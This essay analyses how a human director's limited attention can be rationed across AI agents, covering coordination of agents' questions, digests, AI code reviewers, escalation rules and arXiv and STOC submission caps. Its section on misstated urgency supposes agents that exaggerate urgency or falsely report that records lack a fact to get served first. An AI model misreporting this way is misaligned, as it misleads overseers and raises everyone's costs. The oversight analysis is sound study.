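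Suppose two agents are blocked until a manager answers them, their delay weights are 4 and 1, and the manager is available half the time. An answer then takes two periods on average. If each agent had its own manager, the total weighted delay would be 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. With one manager, the agent with weight 1 goes second and waits four periods on average, so the total is 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12. Sharing the manager adds 2 to the weighted delay. For blocked tasks like these, the increase always equals the smaller weight divided by the manager's availability.

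These prices make a very large calculation manageable. To find the best plan for many tasks exactly, one would have to consider every combination of states the tasks could be in, and each added task multiplies the number of combinations. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly. It then estimates the future cost of any situation as:

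estimated cost = sum of the costs of each task alone + sum of the prices for each pair

In each period, the policy chooses the searches, work and questions that minimize the immediate cost plus this estimate. With 48 tasks, which form 1,128 pairs, a personal computer can make each decision in 44 milliseconds.

The estimate is exact when no more than two tasks still lack their facts. When every missing fact has to come from the manager, the policy's total delay is at most twice the minimum possible. The policy can go wrong because comparing tasks in pairs can miss congestion among many of them. Suppose the manager is always available and 12 agents each have nine periods of work left. The manager can answer any two of them in time, so the estimated delay for every pair is zero, but can't answer all 12 in nine periods. If the policy postponed questions whenever postponing seemed to add no delay,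 the total delay would be 163 instead of 114. Wang and colleagues avoid this by having the policy break ties in favor of getting a question answered.

### How well the pairwise policy works

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
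|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent plans as if it had its own manager | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Most of the 18% to 31% savings over the three simple rules come from each agent's own judgment about when to search and when to ask. An agent that ignores the others but weighs searching against asking sensibly gets within 1.24% of the optimum. For someone with three or four agents, improving that judgment would bring most of the benefit. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations, the pairwise policy saved 2.3% over separate planning when there were four tasks and 12.1% when there were 48.

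They also tried the policy with real language-model agents, each choosing a supplier. The agents searched documents that included outdated and irrelevant ones, and a script played the manager. The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 supplier choices, so differences in cost came only from when they searched and asked. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, each with ten sets of four tasks, although it tied with two other rules when the manager was always available and searching was expensive.

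Coordination helped most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and the search cost was 1.5, where the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with separate planning. The saving varied so much between the ten sets (a standard deviation of 27.2%) that it could be due to chance, but the model had predicted a saving of 9.4%.

The saving arises because one agent's search can also shorten another agent's wait. A search has a 24% chance of success. For an agent that has finished its other work, success saves 0.5 for the answer and 4 for an average wait of four periods. The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 to that agent, too little to justify the search. But if a second agent is also waiting for the manager, success shortens its wait by four periods too, and the search is worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 to the two together, which is enough to justify it. In this setting,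 agents that planned separately never searched and asked four questions per set, while under the pairwise policy they made 3.6 searches and asked three questions.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the director's answers are always correct and that searches never mislead an agent. In practice, a director may misread a question or, after a long series of them, answer without reading it, and a record may be out of date.

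The agents in the model also never guess, though real agents often do. Suppose an answer takes two periods to arrive, a guess is right nine times in ten, and a wrong guess takes three periods to repair. Guessing then loses 0.3 periods on average, while waiting loses two. This holds only if somebody notices the wrong guesses, and a director who has never seen the question is unlikely to look for them. Wang and colleagues suggest adding guesses to the model, which would make asking partly a choice between preventing errors and repairing them.

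The policy relies on estimates of how likely the records are to contain each fact, how well the agents search and how often the director is available. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong estimates. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case the cost was 10.3% above it. In that case the estimate of the director's availability was too low, which is an easy mistake to make when the director's schedule changes.

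Real directors also tend to answer questions in batches, perhaps six after lunch and then none until evening. In the model, availability in one period doesn't affect availability in the next, every answer takes the same time, and switching between tasks takes no time. The fan-out research suggests that switching matters a good deal. If it does, the director should sometimes answer two questions about the same project together, even when a question about another project is slightly more urgent.

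### When agents misstate urgency

Wang and colleagues assume that one central controller knows the true delay weight of every task and decides what all the agents do. In practice, the agent that asks a question is often the one that reports how urgent it is. The engineer whose agents treated trivial and serious matters as equal emergencies had reason to doubt those reports.

The model provides an estimate of the damage. In the example of two blocked tasks with weights of 4 and 1, if the agent with the less urgent task reports a weight of 8, it gets its answer first, and the total weighted delay is 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 instead of 12. If both agents report the same weight and the manager picks at random, the average is 15.

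Exaggeration does harm even when every agent exaggerates equally and the order of the questions stays the same. In the earlier example, the agent with no other work and an even chance of finding its fact should search first. If it acts as though its delay weight were 10 instead of 1, it asks immediately. The chance that the manager will have to answer rises from 50% to 75%, as it did for the agent with other work, but this time the extra interruptions outweigh the time saved.

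Agents can also gain by misstating how well they can find answers without the manager. In the example with three tasks, A's agent should search the records while the manager answers B. If it reports that the records can't contain the fact it needs, the manager will answer A first. A's expected delay cost then falls from 5 to 4, while the expected total for all three tasks rises from 7.36 to 7.65. An agent trained only to finish its own task quickly might learn to make such reports without anyone intending it to. The risk seems greater when the agents work for different departments or firms, because nobody then has both the authority to set all the weights and a reason to minimize the total.

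If all the agents work for one director, the simplest remedy is for the director to set the delay weights when assigning tasks, perhaps by giving deadlines. This takes a little attention in advance, but the agents then can't exaggerate how urgent their tasks are. It works less well for problems that arise partway through a task, such as an agent discovering that it has been deleting records, because only the agent may know how serious they are. The director could let agents report the urgency of these problems and later check a sample of the reports, as with finished work. Claims that a fact wasn't in the records are especially easy to check, since another agent can search for it. Fees or quotas on questions might also discourage exaggeration, but they could discourage an agent from reporting a real emergency.

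## Filtering and rationing demands on attention

Even if agents ask the right questions in the right order, they may write far more than their director can read. The director can add a filter, such as an AI tool that summarizes or reviews the output, or make the agents send less. Under Simon's condenser rule, a filter saves attention only if it takes over more reading than it creates. Some AI tools easily meet this condition, but others don't.

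### What a digest saves

The rule becomes a sum once it includes the work a filter causes:

attention saved = reading avoided − reading the filter's output − checking the filter − handling its errors

Suppose a director's agents write 200,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading them all takes 800 minutes. An AI filter condenses them into a 5,000-word digest, which takes 20 minutes to read. The director also audits 5% of the original text, which takes 40 minutes, and loses 15 minutes to false alarms. The filter saves 800 − 20 − 40 − 15 = 725 minutes a day.

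That figure assumes the director would otherwise have read everything, but nobody reads for 13 hours a day. If the director used to read only the most important tenth, which took 80 minutes, the filter saves only five minutes of attention. It may still be a big improvement, because the director now learns something about all of the output instead of a tenth of it.

The sum also leaves out faults that the digest omits. Say it omits *m* faults a day that a full reading would have caught, and each takes *L* minutes to repair later. The audit catches 5% of them on average, so:

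attention saved = 725 − 0.95·m·L

If the filter omits two faults a day and each loses an hour, it still saves 611 minutes. It stops saving time when *m* times *L* reaches about 763 minutes, which could happen with 13 one-hour faults a day, or with one fault every six working days that takes two 40-hour weeks to repair. Other harm can be converted to minutes at the shadow price of attention and added to the total. At 20 dollars a minute, losing a customer worth 6,000 dollars counts as 300 minutes.

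The audit prevents little of this damage, and its main use is to estimate *m*. It works well for common faults. If the digest omits 13 a day, the audit will find about 13 in a month of 20 working days, and the director will know that something is wrong. But if the digest omits one severe fault every six working days, the audit will find one about every 120 working days, by which time the digest will have omitted 20. For rare and severe faults, the director needs a faster test, such as planting known faults in the output and checking whether the digest includes them.

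### Tools that add messages

Many AI reviewers post comments for a person to read alongside the work. Suppose a change to a program takes 20 minutes to review, and an AI reviewer adds eight comments that take a minute each to read. Three are wrong, and each of those takes another three minutes to rule out. If the person still reads the whole change, the comments add 17 minutes to the review.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. It also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. The instructions given to an AI reviewer matter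 too. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that review agents designed to find every hidden problem can bury real problems among spurious ones.

A tool that gives people more to read can still be worth having. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the papers' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. Under Simon's rule, such a review saves no attention, because nobody was reading the code before. But an error in the code could make the paper's main result wrong, so a warning about it would be well worth a few minutes of reading.

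The same AI reviewer can become a filter if people stop reading the changes it accepts. How safe this is depends on what the reviewer misses and whether another substitute for human reading would miss less.

### Tests and proofs

Automated tests can save the most reading, because a list of passes takes seconds to check, but they also let a fair amount of bad work through. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at 14,446 patches (proposed fixes) by AI agents that had passed the ordinary tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. They found that 18.6% of these patches failed a version of the tests that other researchers had strengthened.

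Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of 90 patches and judged that eight of those labeled incorrect were correct. In seven of these, the test required a detail of the official fix that the bug report didn't mention, such as the wording of a message. So someone has to read the tests as well as the results, and decide whether the tests check what the firm wants.

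The agent may well have written the tests itself. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when Claude generated code for a program written entirely by AI. Claude introduced errors into the tests on eight occasions and into the code itself on four, and corrected them all before saving the work. These numbers are too small to show that agents generally make more errors in tests than in code, but they are no reason to trust an agent's tests more than the rest of its work.

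A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks each step. The reader can then ignore the proof, however long, but must still read the statement and the definitions it uses, to check that the statement is the intended one.

This can be harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. The proof is valid, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the same statement. The statement must also require the program to return exactly the items it received. A reader who knows what sorting is for will spot this gap in a statement of a line or two. For an accounting program, the full statement might include hundreds of pages of tax rules, and a gap would be much easier to overlook.

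### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers need no formal statement, so people can use them on almost anything, and they are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that a person had confirmed and fixed. A Claude model from February 2026 named the known bug among its top five comments for 47.7% of the changes. By July, the best model did so for 71.9%. It also named 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed and people found only after merging the change.

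Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Even at the 71.9% rate, if one change in five contains a bug and the tool always posts five comments per change, a person reads about 35 comments for each bug the tool finds.

Shen and colleagues tested something closer to a filter, because their AI reviewers had to accept or reject each patch. The 90 patches were for Django, a framework for building websites, and all had passed the ordinary tests. By the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could run code but not search the web. More effort helped. Opus, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. All nine combinations of model and effort accepted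 at least 45% of the wrong patches.

Over all 810 reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Suppose a director has 1,000 patches that passed their tests, of which 167 are wrong, the proportion Shen and colleagues counted for Django. An AI reviewer with those average error rates would reject 69 of the wrong patches and 71 of the correct ones. The share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% before review to 11.4% among those accepted.

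The director reads only the 140 patches the AI reviewer rejected, instead of all 1,000. Compared with trusting the tests alone, this adds 140 patches to read and stops 69 faults, or about one fault for every two patches read. That would be a good use of attention in many firms. But 98 wrong patches still get through, so the reviewer can't replace the director's own reading where a single bad patch could do serious harm.

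These patches were unusually hard to judge because every wrong one had already passed a set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked, so some apparent misses may be reasonable readings of an unclear request. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds a system that has an AI reviewer check each change, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make the reviewers look bad.

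### Errors that AI reviewers share

Like Deutsch's duplicate filters, two AI reviewers help most if they miss different faults. If each misses 45% of faults independently, about 20% of faults get past both. That share rises to about 25% if the correlation between their misses is 0.21. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information is:

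equivalent independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. A thousand would still be worth fewer than five, so a director can't make up for shared errors by adding more judges of the same sort.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes were more similar among more capable models. Changing the type of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with another kind of AI judge.

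This gives some support to the penalty that Catalini and colleagues assumed when AI checks AI, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is. Most of the evidence compares AI judges with one another, but the concern is that a reviewer may share blind spots with the agent that did the work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected many cases of AI reviewing AI-written code but could not test for shared blind spots, because its data lacked the models' identities and the true faults. To test for them, it proposes planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the author, a related model and an unrelated one.

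*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points to another cause of shared error. A reviewer that sees only the code can check only whether the code is consistent with itself. Without being given the requirement, even a reviewer with entirely different training could not tell that the program in the Python experiment should have subtracted refunds.

### Escalation rules

An escalation rule sends the director only certain decisions and lets the agent make the rest. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention, in which such rules weigh the cost of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent act alone. In its simplest form, the agent should ask when:

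chance of a mistake × harm from the mistake > cost of the interruption

If an interruption takes five minutes, an agent with a 2% chance of making a mistake that takes 100 minutes to repair should go ahead without asking, because the expected loss is two minutes. If the mistake would instead delete records that take 10,000 minutes to restore, the agent should ask first, because the expected loss is 200 minutes.

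The rule fails when the agent is wrongly confident. An agent that puts the chance of deleting the wrong records at one in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of one minute and doesn't ask. For actions that nobody can undo, a rule based on the action alone is safer. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a small mechanism that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent decides. The director then has to understand that mechanism, but not every plan the agent might make.

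The same principle applies after the agent has acted. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification should compare the actual result with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. Counting the records before and after a deletion takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

### Why nobody reads machine code

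Some people expect reading code to become unnecessary. Programmers already rely on compilers, which translate their programs into instructions for the processor, and hardly anyone reads the resulting machine code. On this view, people will soon treat programs written by AI agents the same way, giving instructions in English and ignoring the code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) bases a similar conclusion on how much agents have improved. An early GPT-4 system solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench tasks, and by late 2025 the top agents solved more than 70%. The progress is real, but the benchmark counts a task as solved when the patch passes its tests. If 18.6% of those patches also failed stronger tests, a score of 70% would fall to about 57%.

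The usual objection to comparing agents with compilers is that a compiler follows a precise specification. The programming language defines what each line means, so if the machine code does something else, anyone can show that the compiler is wrong. A request in English leaves many decisions open, so two programs that behave differently may both satisfy it. Compilers also have many users, so a fault that one person finds can be fixed for everyone, while an agent may write a program that only one firm runs.

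The reply is convincing about English requests, but it doesn't show that people must read the code. They need something exact to compare the code with, and that can be shorter than the code. When an agent translates an old program into a new language, the old program is the specification, and people can compare the two programs' outputs without reading either. This is close to what a compiler does, and people will probably stop reading code sooner for this kind of work than for others. For a new product, somebody still has to decide what it should do in hundreds of cases. If a specification precise enough to settle them all is as long as the program, reading it instead of the code saves no attention.

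### When sending costs almost nothing

All these filters act on output that already exists. The alternative is to reduce what arrives, and economists worked out much of the theory for this while studying junk mail and spam. Van Zandt observed in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (2004) that as messages become cheaper to produce and send, their recipients become the main bottleneck. Any charge on sending shifts some of the screening to the senders, who already know what their messages contain.

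Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, treat a recipient's attention as a common resource, like a fishery that anyone can use. Each sender ignores the fact that one more message makes the recipient less likely to read everybody else's. In their model, the recipient can't tell which messages are good before opening them, so opens some at random. Senders keep joining in until the last one just breaks even:

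(messages read ÷ messages sent) × value to the last sender if read = cost of sending

Suppose there are 1,000 possible senders. If the recipient reads a sender's message, the sender gains between 0 and 10 dollars, with the gains spread evenly over that range. Sending costs 50 cents, and the recipient reads 200 messages. The table shows what happens if someone adds a charge of $1.50 per message:

| | No charge | Charge of $1.50 |
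|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 800 | 500 |
| Chance that the recipient reads a given message | 25% | 40% |
| Average value to the sender of a message read | $6.00 | $7.50 |
| Total value of the messages read | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Cost of sending, without the charge | $400 | $250 |
| Charges collected | $0 | $750 |
| Left for the senders | $800 | $500 |

Without the charge, the best message has a 75% chance of going unread, the same as the worst. The charge stops people from sending the 300 least valuable messages, and the total gain, after the cost of sending, rises from 800 to 1,250 dollars. But the senders are worse off as a group unless they get the money back. Van Zandt found that when sending is cheap, a tax can benefit every sender even without a refund, provided senders know enough about who would be interested. Each sender then stops writing to the people least likely to care and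 faces less competition for the attention of the others.

Whether recipients gain from a charge on senders depends on what the recipients want. If the messages worth most to senders also tend to be worth most to recipients, a charge raises the average quality, and Anderson and de Palma show that people then choose to read more. If a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient, the recipient in the example reads 200 messages of the same average quality as before. If the two values conflict, as with Shubik's swindler, a charge could leave the recipient with the worst messages. When people are willing to read more messages than they receive, a charge does harm and a subsidy would help.

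An AI agent can write another report for almost nothing, so without some limit it has little reason to leave one out. The director could give each agent a daily word allowance or charge it for each report, but either works only if the developer has trained or programmed the agent to respond to the limit. Anderson and de Palma found that too many people opt out of telephone marketing, since they ignore what the callers lose. A director has a reason to consider the loss from muting an agent, because the agent's gains are the director's own.

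### Limits at arXiv and STOC

Scientific publishing has recently had to ration attention for much the same reason. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

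On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap while it improved its moderation. Rejected papers count toward the limit, 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. This gives people a reason to screen their own work, as Van Zandt's theory would suggest. It also discourages researchers from splitting one piece of work into several "salami papers".

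According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the rule by, since the total might have been higher without it. But a cap of two affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers, so it doesn't limit growth from new submitters with one paper each. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all of its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

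Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record each month, even though AI tools let people do good research faster. The objection is fair insofar as the cap applies regardless of quality, so it can make a researcher hold back a third excellent paper while it allows someone else to submit two poor ones. A fee would let that researcher pay to submit the third paper, but it would also favor rich laboratories. Removing the cap would not give moderators more time, so papers would wait longer or receive less scrutiny.

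STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a different mixture of rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* raises the concern that people can now use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions and made the papers public with their authors' names. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without the rules. STOC has since listed 1,665 submissions.

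Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, while submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000. We can't tell from these comparisons how many papers STOC would have received without its limits. The five-paper limit may have had little effect, since few researchers would have five papers ready for one conference.

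The more interesting rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Making one is a modest chore for people who understand their work and much harder for people who don't, so the burden falls mostly on those whose submissions the committee wants to discourage. A fee or a quota would affect both groups alike. A good talk shows that the author understands the proof, but the proof may still be wrong. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the video but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching 25 minutes of video for each of the 1,665 papers would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, though a few minutes per video may often be enough.

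Saving one group's attention can also use up another's. STOC's *Call for Papers* required authors to submit every paper to arXiv by November 2, just as arXiv was trying to reduce its load. Those 1,665 papers equal about 4% of arXiv's October total, so the requirement may account for a noticeable part of the record, although many of them would have gone to arXiv anyway.

### Who decides what the director sees

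People form their goals partly from what they read, but the attention account assumes that the director's goals are fixed and that an omission is a fault only if the director would have cared about it. Suppose agents answer a firm's customers, and the director's daily digest reports the cost and speed of the replies but not how many customers gave up in frustration. After six months, the director may have set targets for cost and speed, and the agents may be meeting them. The digest then looks accurate and complete because the director has come to care about the things it covers.

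A filter can have this effect unintentionally, but some suppliers may intend it. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models decision-makers with limited attention and interested parties who try to influence where it goes. Competition between these parties can leave the decision-maker knowing less, because together they supply too much information. A firm that sells both the agents and the tool that summarizes their work has an interest in what the summary emphasizes. It could mislead a director without saying anything false, by listing every small success and putting the one serious failure several pages in.

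Asking a different AI for a second opinion may not be enough. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten leading models on finding bugs in 20 software projects and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The models tended to agree with one another but not with the maintainers. They may well have found real bugs that nobody had fixed yet, but maintainers who relied on their list would probably work on different problems from the ones they would have chosen, and a second model would seem to confirm that the list was right. Deutsch's case for redundancy therefore supports keeping at least one source that no AI has filtered, such as a weekly hour of reading customers' letters.

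Human assistants influence their superiors in the same way, and Simon's minister never saw most of the dispatches either. But ministers have different assistants, whose biases partly cancel out across a government. If thousands of directors use the same few models to decide what deserves their attention, they could all miss the same things.

A large firm could measure how much digests influence its directors by randomly assigning each director one of two digests of the same work, then comparing the goals the two groups set over the following months. If the goals differ consistently between the groups, whoever designed the digests is making part of the directors' decisions.
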